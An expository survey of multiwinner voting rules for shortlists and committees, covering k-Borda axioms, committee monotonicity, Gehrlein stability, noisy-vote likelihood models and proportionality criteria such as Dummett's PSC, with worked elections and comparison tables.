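Gassi and Steffen's axioms exclude SNTV, as the fixed-majority criterion did, because SNTV distinguishes first place from the rest of the top k. But top-k proportional approval satisfies all of their axioms, even though it fails the fixed-majority criterion. Each additional committee member in a voter's top k adds to the score, so replacing a candidate who is in nobody's top k with one who is in somebody's always raises it. Under plurality, a majority always gets its way and voters need only name their favourites, but extending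 these two properties to committees leads to different sets of rules.

### Four axioms for k-Borda

The characterisation of k-Borda covers more ground than the results above, because it doesn't assume a committee scoring rule from the start. Debord's theorem in *An axiomatic characterization of Borda's k-choice function* singles out k-Borda by neutrality, the winners-only form of consistency (the shared winners of two electorates are the winners when they merge) and two further axioms:

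- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's top k candidates are the only winning committee.
- Cancellation: if every head-to-head contest between two candidates is tied, all committees tie.

Cancellation is the axiom that leads to Borda points. A voter gives each candidate one Borda point for every candidate ranked lower, so a candidate's Borda score is their total votes across all their head-to-head contests. If every contest is tied, all candidates have the same score.

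SNTV, Bloc and Chamberlin–Courant use information that head-to-head contests between candidates leave out. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates a, b, c, another ranks them c, b, a, and there are two seats. Every head-to-head contest is tied 1–1, and all three possible committees tie under k-Borda. SNTV and Chamberlin–Courant elect {a, c}, which includes each voter's first choice. Bloc elects b with either a or c, because both voters rank b in their top two.

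Together, consistency and cancellation imply that the winning committees depend only on the margins in head-to-head contests. Suppose two electorates P and Q have the same margins, and let R contain the reverse of every ballot in P. Every contest is tied in P + R, so by cancellation all committees win, and by consistency P + Q + R has the same winners as Q. Every contest is also tied in Q + R, so P + Q + R has the same winners as P. Therefore P and Q elect the same committees. The theorem doesn't need to assume anonymity because the margins don't depend on who cast which ballot.

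*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) gives the corresponding axioms for rules that rank the candidates. When there is only one voter, faithfulness requires the result to match that voter's complete ranking. The paper credits Nitzan and Rubinstein with characterising the Borda ranking in 1981. A department that accepts these axioms for ranking all its applicants and then interviews the top k is also using k-Borda.

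It is less clear whether a department should accept cancellation. In the three-candidate election, half the voters rank a first, half rank a last, and all rank b in the middle. Cancellation requires a and b to tie, but a department might reasonably want to interview the applicant whom some of its members consider outstanding. Bloc satisfies neutrality, faithfulness and consistency, so a department that chooses Bloc over k-Borda gives up only one of the four axioms, cancellation.

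## Should a longer shortlist contain the shorter one?

Unlike the axioms so far, committee monotonicity compares elections with different numbers of seats but the same ballots. Roughly, it requires that raising k by one adds a member and removes nobody.

The idea comes from disputes over dividing a parliament's seats among states. In 1880 the chief clerk of the United States census office noticed that Alabama would receive eight seats in a House of 299 members but only seven in a House of 300. *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) mentions this "Alabama paradox" as an early sign that the property matters. The property is called house monotonicity in work on dividing seats, and Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho called it enlargement consistency when they studied it for committees in 2008.

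### Two conditions

If a rule always returns a single committee, the definition is simple: the winners for k seats must all be among the winners for k + 1. Rules that can return several tied committees have to meet two conditions:

- Every winning committee of size k is part of some winning committee of size k + 1.
- Every winning committee of size k + 1 contains some winning committee of size k.

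The following election shows why the second condition is necessary. Two voters rank the candidates b, a, c, one ranks them a, c, b, and one ranks them c, a, b. With one seat, the Chamberlin–Courant rule is the same as Borda, and a wins with 5 points against 4 for b and 3 for c. With two seats, {a, b} and {b, c} tie with 7 points, and {a, c} has 6. The first condition holds here because a is in {a, b}. But if a draw settles the tie in favour of {b, c}, the committee leaves out a, the only winner for one seat, and the second condition rules this out.

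Even under a rule that meets both conditions, a tie can lead to a longer shortlist that leaves out someone on the shorter one. Suppose three candidates tie under SNTV. A draw for one seat might pick the first of them, and a fresh draw for two seats might pick the other two. Organisers can avoid this by drawing lots once for a complete order of the tied candidates and using that order whatever the value of k.

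### One profile, four committee sizes

In the twelve-voter election used earlier, five voters rank the candidates a, c, d, e, b; four rank them b, c, d, e, a; and three rank them d, e, c, b, a. The table shows which candidates win as k rises.

| Seats | k-Borda | SNTV | Bloc | Chamberlin–Courant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a | a | c |
| 2 | c, d | a, b | a, c | a, d |
| 3 | a, c, d | a, b, d | a, c, d | a, b, d |
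| 4 | a, b, c, d | a, b, d and either c or e | b, c, d, e | a, b, d and either c or e |

k-Borda and SNTV add one candidate at a time. Chamberlin–Courant elects c to a single seat, because c is the best compromise, but drops c as soon as there are two. With three seats, a, b and d give every voter their first choice, so c is still not needed.

Bloc elects candidate a to committees of one, two and three, but not to the committee of four. With four seats, Bloc counts the top four places, so each voter gives a point to every candidate except the one they rank last. Seven voters rank a last, more than for any other candidate, so a gets the fewest points.

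STV also fails committee monotonicity, although it elects and eliminates candidates one at a time. Elkind and colleagues give an example with 24 voters: 11 rank the candidates a, b, c, d, three rank them b, c, a, d, four rank them c, d, a, b, and six rank them d, c, a, b. With one seat, a candidate needs 13 votes. STV eliminates b and then d, and c wins with 13. With two seats, a candidate needs only nine votes, so a wins a seat immediately and two surplus votes pass to b. Now c has the fewest votes, so STV eliminates c first, and d takes the other seat. The number of votes needed depends on k, so changing k can alter the order of eliminations from the start.

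### Staring's paradox

With three candidates, Bloc drops its single-seat winner from the two-seat committee whenever the candidate with the most first places also has the most last places. The smallest example in Elkind and colleagues has four voters, with the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, a > c > b and c > b > a. Candidate a wins a single seat with two first places. With two seats, {b, c} wins, because b and c are each in three voters' top two and a is in only two.

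Staring (1986) found a more extreme case, in which the winning committee of three shares no member with the winning committee of two, and the winning committee of four shares no member with either. This became known as the increasing committee size paradox. Kamwa (2013), in *The increasing committee size paradox with small number of candidates*, uses the name even when only one member loses a seat, and calculates how likely this is with three candidates.

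An election like Staring's needs at least nine candidates. This example has nine (a₁ and a₂, b₁ to b₃, and c₁ to c₄) and 24 voters. Eighteen voters have one a and one c in their top two places, and the other six have one b and one c there. All 24 rank a b third and a c fourth. Candidates with the same letter share these places equally, which gives the following Bloc scores.

| Seats | Each a | Each b | Each c | Winners |
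|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **9** | 2 | 6 | a₁, a₂ |
| 3 | 9 | **10** | 6 | b₁, b₂, b₃ |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | **12** | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ |

The ballots are the same in every row. For each added seat, Bloc counts one more place on every ballot. This adds 24 points, and in this example they all go to candidates who were not on the previous committee.

### Cutting a ranking at k

k-Borda and SNTV avoid these problems because each ranks all the candidates and then takes the top k. Elkind and colleagues call any rule that works this way a best-k rule. The ranking may come from any method, as long as it does not depend on k, and there may be several tied rankings, in which case the top k of each is a winning committee. They prove that a rule is committee monotone if and only if it is a best-k rule.

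In one direction, if W is the top k of some ranking, then adding the candidate in place k + 1 gives a winning committee of size k + 1, and removing the candidate in place k gives one of size k − 1.

For the converse, let W be a winning committee of size k under a committee-monotone rule. By the first condition, W is part of a winning committee with one more member, which is part of a still larger one, and so on up to the full set of candidates. By the second condition, W contains a winning committee with one member fewer, and so on down to a single candidate. These committees form a chain in which each adds one candidate to the one before, and the order in which candidates join is a ranking with W as its top k. Collecting the rankings from all such chains gives a best-k rule with the same winners.

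Therefore, no method of ranking the candidates can reproduce Bloc, STV or Chamberlin–Courant for every k. The theorem also covers rankings that do not come from points. Choosing the top k candidates in Kemeny's ranking is committee monotone, and so is the greedy version of Chamberlin–Courant, which adds members one at a time.

*Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies the two conditions to standards of efficiency rather than to voting rules. A committee is Pareto-optimal if no other committee of the same size is better for one voter and at least as good for everyone else. When voters value a committee at the sum of its members' utilities, some Pareto-optimal pairs are not part of any Pareto-optimal committee of three. The paper's stricter standard, fractional Pareto-optimality, satisfies both conditions. Every committee that meets this standard consists of the k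 highest scorers under some weighting of the voters, so adding the next-highest scorer gives a larger committee that also meets it.

### Why only separable scoring rules pass

Among committee scoring rules, only the separable ones are committee monotone. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of seats. With one seat, a committee scoring rule is a single-winner rule that gives candidates points for their position in each ranking. If the rule is committee monotone, it must score committees of two, three or more members by adding up those same points over the members.

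The main idea is in the step from one seat to two. If the two-seat scoring function is not a rescaled sum of the single-seat points, there is a mix of ballots for which candidate a has more points than b, but {b, x} scores higher than {a, x}. For example, suppose that under Chamberlin–Courant four voters rank three candidates x, a, b and two rank them b, a, x. Then a has 6 Borda points and b has 4, but {b, x} scores 12 and {a, x} only 10.

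This is not yet a failure of committee monotonicity, because x wins the single seat with 8 points. To produce one, we add one voter with the ranking a, b, x and another with b, a, x. These two ballots treat a and b equally, so b remains two points behind a, and {a, x} remains two points behind {b, x}. But x gains no points, and the totals are now 9 for a, 8 for x and 7 for b. Candidate a now wins a single seat, while {b, x} wins two seats with 15 points.

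Under another rule, the winning pair might be *a* and some candidate *y* other than *x*. The proof covers this case by choosing the added ballots so that *a*, *x* and *b* have the most points, in that order, and *x*'s total is closer to *a*'s than to *b*'s. A committee-monotone rule must then elect *a* and one other candidate. That candidate cannot be *x*, since {*a*, *x*} loses to {*b*, *x*}, so it is some *y* with no more points than *b*.

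Now suppose we copy this election, exchange a and y on every ballot in the copy, and merge it with the original. In the merged election, a and y have equal totals, and x has more points than either because x was above their average. So x wins when there is a single seat, and every winning pair must include x. But in both the original and the copy, {a, y} scores more than every pair containing x, so it also does in the merged election. This contradiction shows that the two-seat function cannot conflict with the single-seat points. The same argument works for larger committees, except that the two committees we compare share several members and x is the one with the fewest points.

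The theorem rules out every compromise described earlier between k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant. A q-HarmonicBorda rule with q = 0.1 almost always agrees with k-Borda, but in some elections it drops a member when k increases.

Every committee-monotone committee scoring rule is also non-crossing monotone, because separable rules are weakly separable. Faliszewski and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, since one property concerns a change in the number of seats and the other a change on a ballot. The implication can fail for rules outside this class, such as greedy Chamberlin–Courant, which is committee monotone but not non-crossing monotone.

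### When the axiom is worth having

Barberà and Coelho argue for the axiom in shortlisting, although they also show that it conflicts with a natural requirement about majority contests. Elkind and colleagues agree that it is "imperative" for choosing the finalists of a competition. If the five best applicants are chosen on individual merit, all five must also be among the six best. This argument applies even to a department that will never interview more than five, because a rule that violates the axiom is not ranking applicants on individual merit.

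A rule can pass the test without being good at finding excellent candidates. SNTV passes, but Faliszewski and colleagues point to experiments in which its committees resemble Chamberlin–Courant's more than k-Borda's. They also mention a news article that used SNTV to pick individuals. It listed the ten best ski jumpers of all time by the number of World Cup competitions each had won, so each competition acted as a voter.

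A rule that satisfies the axiom can still remove other members of a shortlist when one withdraws. Suppose 13 voters elect two of four candidates under SNTV. Six rank a first, three of them with c second and three with d second. Three voters rank b first, two rank c first and two rank d first, so a and b win. If a withdraws and the organisers recount the ballots without a, c and d have five first places each and b still has three, so b loses its seat too. *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives* calculates the probability of such results when one of four candidates drops out, and credits this "leaving member paradox" to Staring as well. A department can avoid the paradox by keeping the original ranking and inviting the next person on it.

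For representative bodies, the main objection to committee monotonicity dates to Duncan Black's 1958 work. Black considered voters spread along a left-right line who prefer candidates closer to their own position. The natural choice for a single seat is the candidate in the centre. For two seats, a moderate from each side seems more representative, since pairing the centrist with a candidate from one side neglects the other.

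For example, suppose a left-wing candidate l, a centrist c and a right-wing candidate r are running. Three voters rank them l, c, r, one ranks them c, l, r, one ranks them c, r, l, and three rank them r, c, l. Candidate c beats each of the others by five votes to three. Chamberlin–Courant elects c when there is one seat and {l, r} when there are two. No committee-monotone rule can make both choices. k-Borda elects c and then adds l or r, so either the left or the right has no member. SNTV elects {l, r} when there are two seats, but gives a single seat to l or r, because only two voters rank c first.

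Aziz and colleagues accept that committee monotonicity makes committees less representative, but consider it necessary in many cases where the number of winners is uncertain. A lecturer who lets students vote on course topics may expect to cover six and then have time for eight. A website that recommends ten hotels may have a "show more" button, and a user who clicks it does not want the first ten to disappear. An award committee may decide how many prizes to give only after seeing how strong the nominees are. All three selections should also reflect a range of tastes or kinds of achievement, so k-Borda would not be enough. Aziz and colleagues therefore construct committee monotone rules that still guarantee large groups of like-minded voters their share of the seats.

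## Which rule should draw up a shortlist?

If a department uses a committee scoring rule and wants a longer shortlist always to contain the shorter one, it needs a separable rule. It still has to decide how many points each place in a ranking should earn.

### Points for each place

One sensible test is whether a rule makes the top k candidates the only winning committee when all voters submit the same ranking. A rule passes for a particular k only if it gives place k more points than place k + 1. To pass for every k, it must give each place more points than the one below it.

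SNTV fails this test. If everyone in a department ranks 60 applicants in the same order, the first applicant gets all the points and the other 59 tie on zero. The department then has to draw lots for four of its five interviews. Giving one point to each of the top ten places works only for a list of exactly ten. Bloc passes because it gives one point to each of the top k places, where k is the length of the list. But this means the scores change with k, so a longer Bloc list can drop someone who was on a shorter one.

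Borda points pass this test, and so does any other list of points in which each rank earns less than the one above it. In the twelve-voter election used earlier, five voters rank the candidates a, c, d, e, b; four rank them b, c, d, e, a; and three rank them d, e, c, b, a. The table shows that election scored in five ways.

| Points for places 1 to 5 | a | b | c | d | e | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
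| SNTV: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | **5** | **4** | 0 | 3 | 0 | a, b |
| Cubed Borda: 64, 27, 8, 1, 0 | **320** | 259 | **267** | 264 | 90 | a, c |
| Squared Borda: 16, 9, 4, 1, 0 | 80 | 67 | **93** | **84** | 36 | c, d |
| Borda: 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 20 | 19 | **33** | **30** | 18 | c, d |
| All but last: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 | any two of c, d and e |

The more steeply points rise towards first place, the more it helps to be somebody's favourite. Suppose there are five applicants. Half the judges rank A first and the other half rank A last, while every judge ranks B third. A and B tie under Borda. A beats B if the Borda points are squared, but loses to B if every place except last earns one point.

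There is some reason to include a divisive applicant on a shortlist, since an interview may show which half of the judges is right. But the steep points that favour such applicants also make it easier for a small group to get its shared favourite onto the list.

Under Bloc, each judge names k applicants, in any order, and the k applicants named most often make the shortlist. This is less work for the judges, and a majority that agrees on k people gets all of them. A department that will never change the length of its list might reasonably choose Bloc.

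### Majority contests

A department could instead compare applicants two at a time. William Gehrlein proposed in 1985 that a majority of voters should prefer each committee member to each candidate left out. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017) argues that this standard, now called Gehrlein stability, suits shortlisting. A committee is strongly stable if each member beats each excluded candidate, and weakly stable if ties are also allowed.

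In the twelve-voter election, c beats a by 7 to 5, b by 8 to 4, and both d and e by 9 to 3. Candidate d beats a by 7 to 5, b by 8 to 4, and e by 12 to 0. The k-Borda committee {c, d} is therefore strongly stable. Bloc's {a, c} is not, because d beats a. SNTV's {a, b} does worst, since a loses to all four other candidates and b beats only a.

No committee scoring rule always elects the stable committee when one exists. With one seat, a stable committee is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other, and no system of points for positions always elects that candidate. With three seats in the twelve-voter election, k-Borda elects {a, c, d}, but e beats a by 7 to 5, so the stable committee is {c, d, e}.

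A stable committee may not exist, because majorities can form cycles. To find the strongly stable committees, we can put two candidates in the same group if a chain of wins and ties leads from each to the other. Aziz and colleagues show that these groups can be ordered so that every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one. A strongly stable committee has to consist of whole groups, taken in order from the first. There is therefore at most one for each committee size k, and it exists only if the first group or first several groups have exactly k members in total.

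When an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, cycles cannot occur and a stable committee exists for every k. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) shows that the members of a stable committee are always neighbours on the line, but that Bloc can elect two candidates and leave out one between them who beats them both.

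This can happen with six voters. Two rank the candidates p > q > r > s > t, two rank them in reverse, one ranks them r > q > s > p > t, and one ranks them r > s > q > t > p. Bloc elects {q, s} with three points each, although r beats every other candidate 4 to 2 head-to-head.

### When stability conflicts with a growing list

In *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names* (2008), Barberà and Coelho examined six procedures that institutions use to draw up lists. Assuming voters are sincere, none of the six always selects a weakly stable list when one exists. Barberà and Coelho also proved that any rule that always selects such a list when one exists cannot be committee monotone.

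An election with six voters and four candidates shows the conflict. Three voters put w first, and one ranks the others x, y, z, one y, z, x, and one z, x, y. The other three voters rank x, y and z in the same three ways but put w last. Each other candidate ties with w 3 to 3, while x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 4 to 2.

With one seat, {w} is the only weakly stable committee. With three seats, {x, y, z} is the only one, because any committee containing w leaves out one of the other three candidates, and that candidate beats one of its members. A rule that always respects weak stability must therefore elect w when there is one seat but not when there are three.

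The conflict depends on ties. In this election the ties put all four candidates in one group, so no committee of one, two or three is strongly stable, and strong stability imposes no requirement. Aziz and colleagues point out that electing the k candidates with the most majority wins satisfies both strong stability and committee monotonicity. Each member of a strongly stable committee beats all m − k outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the other m − k − 1 outsiders. The strong version is also easier to use. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) notes that every rule satisfying the weak version is computationally hard, whereas some rules satisfying the strong version are fast.

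With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so the two versions are the same. A department with eleven members can count majority wins to get both a stable list and a growing one.

### How often points produce a stable list

*On some k-scoring rules for committee elections* (Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi, 2019) combines new calculations with figures from an earlier study by Diss and Doghmi. It assumes a very large electorate in which every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. The table shows how often each rule elected the strongly stable committee, when one existed, in simulated elections with six candidates.

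| Seats | k-Borda | Bloc | Chamberlin–Courant | SNTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52% | 85% | 52% |
| 2 | 82% | 54% | 52% | 36% |
| 3 | 82% | 57% | 38% | 34% |
| 4 | 84% | 53% | 36% | 33% |
| 5 | 85% | 52% | 47% | 47% |

The rules do much better on the weaker requirement that the shortlist include the Condorcet winner if there is one. When choosing three of six candidates, k-Borda includes that winner 99.9 per cent of the time, Bloc 97 per cent and SNTV 88 per cent. A candidate who loses head-to-head to every other candidate gets onto the shortlist in 0.03 per cent of cases under k-Borda, 2.5 per cent under Bloc and 14 per cent under SNTV.

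These figures rank the rules clearly, but the percentages would differ in a real department, which has perhaps a dozen voters, many more applicants and opinions that don't follow this random model.

Whether a department should want stability is also debatable. Aziz and colleagues describe 1,000 voters choosing ten of twenty candidates, where 501 voters share one ranking and the other 499 have the exact reverse. The only stable committee is the larger group's top ten. k-Borda and Bloc elect the same ten, so this result comes from judging candidates individually by overall support. But stability can also give odd results where k-Borda does not. In the twelve-voter election, it gives the third interview to e, whom every voter ranks below d, instead of a, whom five voters rank first.

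### Finding the best candidate from unreliable votes

Whether a or e should get that interview depends on what the list is for. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) starts with the example of EteRNA, an online game whose players propose thousands of designs for RNA molecules each week. A laboratory can make only a few of them, which it then tests to find the best. The list succeeds if it includes one great design, even if the others are poor.

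The model assumes a true order of quality that nobody can see. Each voter compares every pair of candidates and gets each comparison right with probability p > 1/2. If the comparisons form a cycle, the voter starts again. Each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order therefore multiplies that ranking's probability by r = (1 − p)/p.

Only one candidate can be the best, so the chance that a list includes the best candidate is the sum of its members' chances of being that candidate. The ideal list of k candidates therefore consists of the k with the highest chances. Apart from ties, a longer ideal list contains every shorter one. Committee monotonicity thus follows from the aim of including the best candidate, without a separate appeal to fairness.

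Calculating these chances is computationally hard in general. But Procaccia and colleagues prove that when the votes are noisy enough, meaning p is close to one half, the ideal list consists of the k candidates with the highest Borda scores. Young had proved this for a single winner.

To see why, write r as 1 − ε, where ε is small. If the votes disagree with a possible true order d times in total, the likelihood of that order is proportional to (1 − ε)^d, which is roughly 1 − εd. The likelihood that a is best is the sum of these values over all orders with a on top. Across those orders, every pair of other candidates appears equally often each way round, so those pairs contribute the same total whichever candidate is on top. The sum therefore depends only on the number of times a voter ranks someone above a. The fewer times this happens, the higher both the likelihood that a is best and a's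 Borda score.

In the twelve-voter election, when the votes are very accurate and r is close to zero, candidate c is the most likely to be best. The likelihood for d is about r⁶ times that for c, and the corresponding factors are r⁸ for a, r¹² for b and r¹⁸ for e. For a to be best, the voters must have been wrong in four contests that a lost by two votes each, which gives the exponent 8. For e to be best, they must have wrongly preferred c to e by 9 to 3 and d to e by 12 to 0, which gives 6 + 12 = 18.

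The order is therefore c, d, a, b, e, which matches the order of the Borda scores. If the aim is to interview the best applicant, candidate a should get the third place whether the votes are very noisy or very accurate. Candidate e would win a majority against candidate a, but is almost certainly worse than d.

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that Borda scores are the right way to find the true top k when the noise is high. In their experiments, lists based on Borda scores did well at more realistic levels of noise too. Where they could calculate the ideal list, the Borda list performed almost as well.

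This is the best argument for choosing Borda points over other lists of points that fall at every step. It assumes that the judges make independent mistakes about a single true order. In EteRNA their mistakes were not independent, because designs that received early votes became more visible and attracted more. In a department, two members may disagree because one wants a good teacher and the other a good researcher, in which case neither is mistaken.

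### Letting the scores decide the length

Unreliable votes are also a reason not to fix k in advance. If the fifth and sixth applicants are one point apart, the difference may mean nothing. In the twelve-voter election the Borda scores are 33, 30, 20, 19 and 18, and the ten-point gap after the second candidate suggests a list of two.

In *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, Lackner and Maly (2022) study shortlists of variable length, using ballots on which voters mark every candidate they find suitable. They require a rule to treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, never to choose a candidate over one with more approvals, and to include all or none of the candidates tied on approvals. Rules that meet these requirements differ only in where they cut off the ranking by approvals. In one of their examples, ten voters give eight candidates 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals.

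| Rule | Who is on the list | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | only the highest scorers | 2 |
| First Majority | enough of the top candidates to hold more than half of all approvals | 3 |
| First gap of 2 | everyone above the first drop of at least two approvals | 4 |
| 50% threshold | everyone whom more than half the voters approve | 5 |
| Next-2 | everyone down to the first candidate with more approvals than the next two combined | 7 |

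Two of these methods are each the only rule that meets certain conditions. If a candidate's place on the list may depend only on who approves that candidate, the rule must list everyone who reaches a threshold of approvals. The rule treats voters alike, so only the number of approvals can matter. More approvals can never hurt, so some minimum number is enough, and it must be the same for all candidates. The Baseball Hall of Fame uses such a rule, with a threshold of 75 per cent.

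The other characterisation starts from the idea that a small difference in approvals should not separate two candidates. Lackner and Maly require that two candidates who differ by fewer than k approvals are either both on the list or both off it. If the list must also have at least one name, it has to include a top scorer, then everyone fewer than k approvals behind, then everyone fewer than k behind them, and so on until there is a gap of at least k. The shortest list that meets these requirements stops at the first such gap, and Lackner and Maly call this rule First k-Gap.

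The drawback is that there may be no gap. With 100 voters, 30 candidates and g = 5, the scores can fall from 100 to 0 in steps of four or less. The rule then has to include a candidate whom nobody approves, or leave out one whom everybody approves.

Lackner and Maly tested the rules on simulated elections of this size. As voters became worse at judging quality, only cutting at the first gap of five produced much longer lists, so it still included the best candidate most of the time. When some voters were biased against about half the candidates, a group that always included the best one, no rule produced longer lists. Taking a fixed number of names from the top, plus any ties, then worked best.

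Lackner and Maly also used 78 nomination votes from the Hugo Awards, an annual set of prizes for science fiction. A list of the top six, plus ties, would have included the eventual winner in 77 of them, with an average length of 6.09. Cutting the list earlier if there was a gap of about 30 per cent of the voters reduced the average to 5.96 without losing another winner. The gain is small, and they chose the size of the gap using the same data. For most purposes they recommend a target length with an earlier cut at a large gap, or a plain target length when there is little trust in the voters' accuracy.

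### When one person chooses from the list

A shortlist also divides power between the people who write it and the people who choose from it. Under the rule of k names, a committee votes to select k candidates, and one person outside the committee appoints one of them. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) reports that institutions have used versions of this method since the distant past and that many countries still do.

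If k is 1, the committee makes the appointment, and if k equals the number of candidates, the outsider does. Suppose the outsider's favourite in the twelve-voter election is a. Under k-Borda, the list of one contains only c and the list of two contains c and d, so the outsider can't appoint a until the list has three names. Under Bloc, a is on the lists of one, two and three, but not on the list of four. Adding a name reliably gives the outsider more choice only if the rule is committee monotone.

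In *Balancing the Power to Appoint Officers*, Barberà and Coelho (2012) study a common version in which each committee member votes for v candidates and the k with the most votes form the list. If members vote for their favourites, v = 1 gives SNTV and v = k gives Bloc. The paper examines how the choice of v and k affects the balance of power, since a member who expects the outsider to appoint a particular candidate may vote to keep that candidate off the list.

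Stability has a clearer purpose when an outsider makes the appointment than when a department makes its own final choice. If the list is {c, d}, no majority of the committee would have preferred someone left off the list to the person the outsider appoints. If SNTV produces {a, b}, the outsider can appoint a, who loses to every other candidate head-to-head.

### Drawing up a list for other people to vote on

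A large electorate may also use a shortlist. Cambridge, Massachusetts, lets residents propose and vote on projects for part of the city budget. Each round draws over 1,000 proposals, which volunteers reduce to about 20 for the ballot. Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) use this case in *Shortlisting* to argue that shortlisting differs from electing a committee, because a shortlist only limits the options for a later decision, while a committee is the final decision.

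In one of their examples, four voters reduce five projects, A to E, to a shortlist of four, then fund two of those. Each voter has a different favourite among A, B, C and D, and all four rank E second. {A, B, C, D} looks ideal as a committee of four because it includes everyone's favourite, but funding any two of its projects leaves two voters without theirs, and both would have preferred E to either funded project. SNTV selects this shortlist. k-Borda always includes E, which has 12 points, because no other project can have more than 10.

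Elkind and colleagues propose judging a shortlist by the decision it leads to. A procedure "recovers" a property if the final choice from the shortlist has that property according to the voters' preferences over all the original options. If the final vote always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, the shortlist only needs to include that candidate, because removing other candidates does not change the majority contests between those who remain. In simulations by Diss and colleagues, when k-Borda chose three of six candidates, the shortlist almost always included the Condorcet winner if there was one.

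Recovery is harder if the final vote uses Borda points. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Candidate b has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for c. The k-Borda shortlist of two is {a, b}, but a then beats b by 3 to 2 in the final vote.

Elkind and colleagues want standards for the shortlist as well as the outcome, reflecting the views of both the voters and the people who draw up the list. If half the voters approve a project that would not have won, leaving it off the ballot does not change the result, but its supporters may feel manipulated and stay away next time.

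Elkind and colleagues say there has been little principled work on how to draw up a shortlist. The one exception they mention, by Rey and colleagues, studies both stages of a budget vote but assumes that the people drawing up the list know everyone's preferences. The volunteers in Cambridge don't, and finding out would mean asking residents to read 1,000 proposals. Elkind and colleagues suggest that machine learning predictions could help, provided the procedure still works tolerably when the predictions are wrong. They also call for research on how long a list should be, since a longer one makes recovery easier but gives voters more to read.

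Their basic model keeps each voter's preferences the same in both stages. This is reasonable for a budget vote, but a hiring department interviews candidates because it expects its preferences to change. The model of Procaccia and colleagues, in which a later test reveals which shortlisted candidate is best, is closer to hiring.

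## How well do committee scoring rules represent voters in proportion?

When most members of a hiring department agree on every name, their choices may fill the whole shortlist with little harm, but in a parliament the same result would leave a large minority without a seat. In Thiele's example, 80 voters support one party and 20 support another, so the fair division of five seats is clearly four to one. But voters who rank individual candidates don't say which party or group they belong to, so a test of proportionality has to be based on groups identified from the rankings.

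### Solid coalitions and quotas

The philosopher Michael Dummett proposed a test of proportional representation in 1984. A solid coalition is a group of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above every other candidate, in any order within the set. Suppose n voters elect k candidates, and let ℓ be a whole number. Dummett's axiom, proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC), requires that if a solid coalition has at least ℓ × n/k voters, at least ℓ of its candidates win seats, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ.

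The number n/k is the Hare quota, the number of voters per seat. A stricter version, Droop-PSC, applies to coalitions of more than ℓ × n/(k+1) voters, where n/(k+1) is the Droop quota. At most k candidates can each have more than n/(k+1) first places, so the smaller quota never requires more than k seats. Janson points out in *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* (2018) that the two versions differ only in this threshold. One can therefore also ask how large a coalition must be before a given rule protects it.

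The twelve-voter election used earlier has two seats, so the Hare quota is 6 and the Droop quota is 4. Droop-PSC requires a seat for a, because the five voters who rank a first exceed the Droop quota. It doesn't require one for b, because the four voters who rank b first only equal the quota. SNTV, Bloc and Chamberlin–Courant all elect a. k-Borda elects {c, d} and top-2 proportional approval elects {c, d} or {c, e}, so both fail Droop-PSC. With the Hare quota, five voters are too few to claim a seat, and all ten committees pass.

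The k-Borda result is defensible because the five voters who rank a first get their second and third choices, and the other seven all rank a last. Neither fact affects PSC, which depends only on whether a group is large enough and whether its own candidates win.

### Two weaker tests

PSC covers coalitions of every size and sets of every size. Elkind and colleagues test rules against simpler conditions in the same spirit:

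- Solid coalitions property: if at least n/k voters rank the same candidate first, every winning committee contains that candidate.
- Consensus committee property: if k candidates share all the first places, and each has n/k of them (rounded up or down), those k candidates are the only winning committee.

SNTV has the solid coalitions property. If a candidate has at least n/k first places, at most k − 1 others can have as many, so the candidate is always among the top k.

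Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe's rule, which makes each committee member represent an equal share of the voters, both fail this criterion. Elkind and colleagues prove this with nine voters, seven candidates and three seats. In one election of that size, two voters rank a first, two rank b first, two rank c first and three rank d first. Of the three who rank d first, one ranks a second, one ranks b second and one ranks c second. The other six all rank e, f and g in places two to four.

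The Hare quota is 3, so d should win a seat. But {a, b, c} gives six voters their first choice and three their second, for 6 × 6 + 3 × 5 = 51 Borda points. The best committees that include d, such as {a, d, e}, score 50. Monroe's rule also elects {a, b, c}, since each of its members can represent exactly three voters without lowering the total.

Elkind and colleagues consider the solid coalitions property desirable but not crucial, even for a parliament. A voter may be well represented without getting their first choice, as the three supporters of d are here. They treat the consensus committee property as more fundamental. Both Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe's rule satisfy it, because the consensus committee gives every voter their first choice.

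k-Borda and Bloc have neither property. In the earlier two-voter election with the ballots a, c, d, b and b, c, d, a, both properties require {a, b}, but c has the highest score under both rules. Top-2 proportional approval fails too, since {a, c} scores 2.5 and {a, b} only 2.

| Rule | Solid coalitions | Consensus committee | Full PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | yes | yes | no |
| Chamberlin–Courant | no | yes | no |
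| Monroe | no | yes | no |
| k-Borda | no | no | no |
| Bloc | no | no | no |
| Top-k proportional approval | no | no | no |

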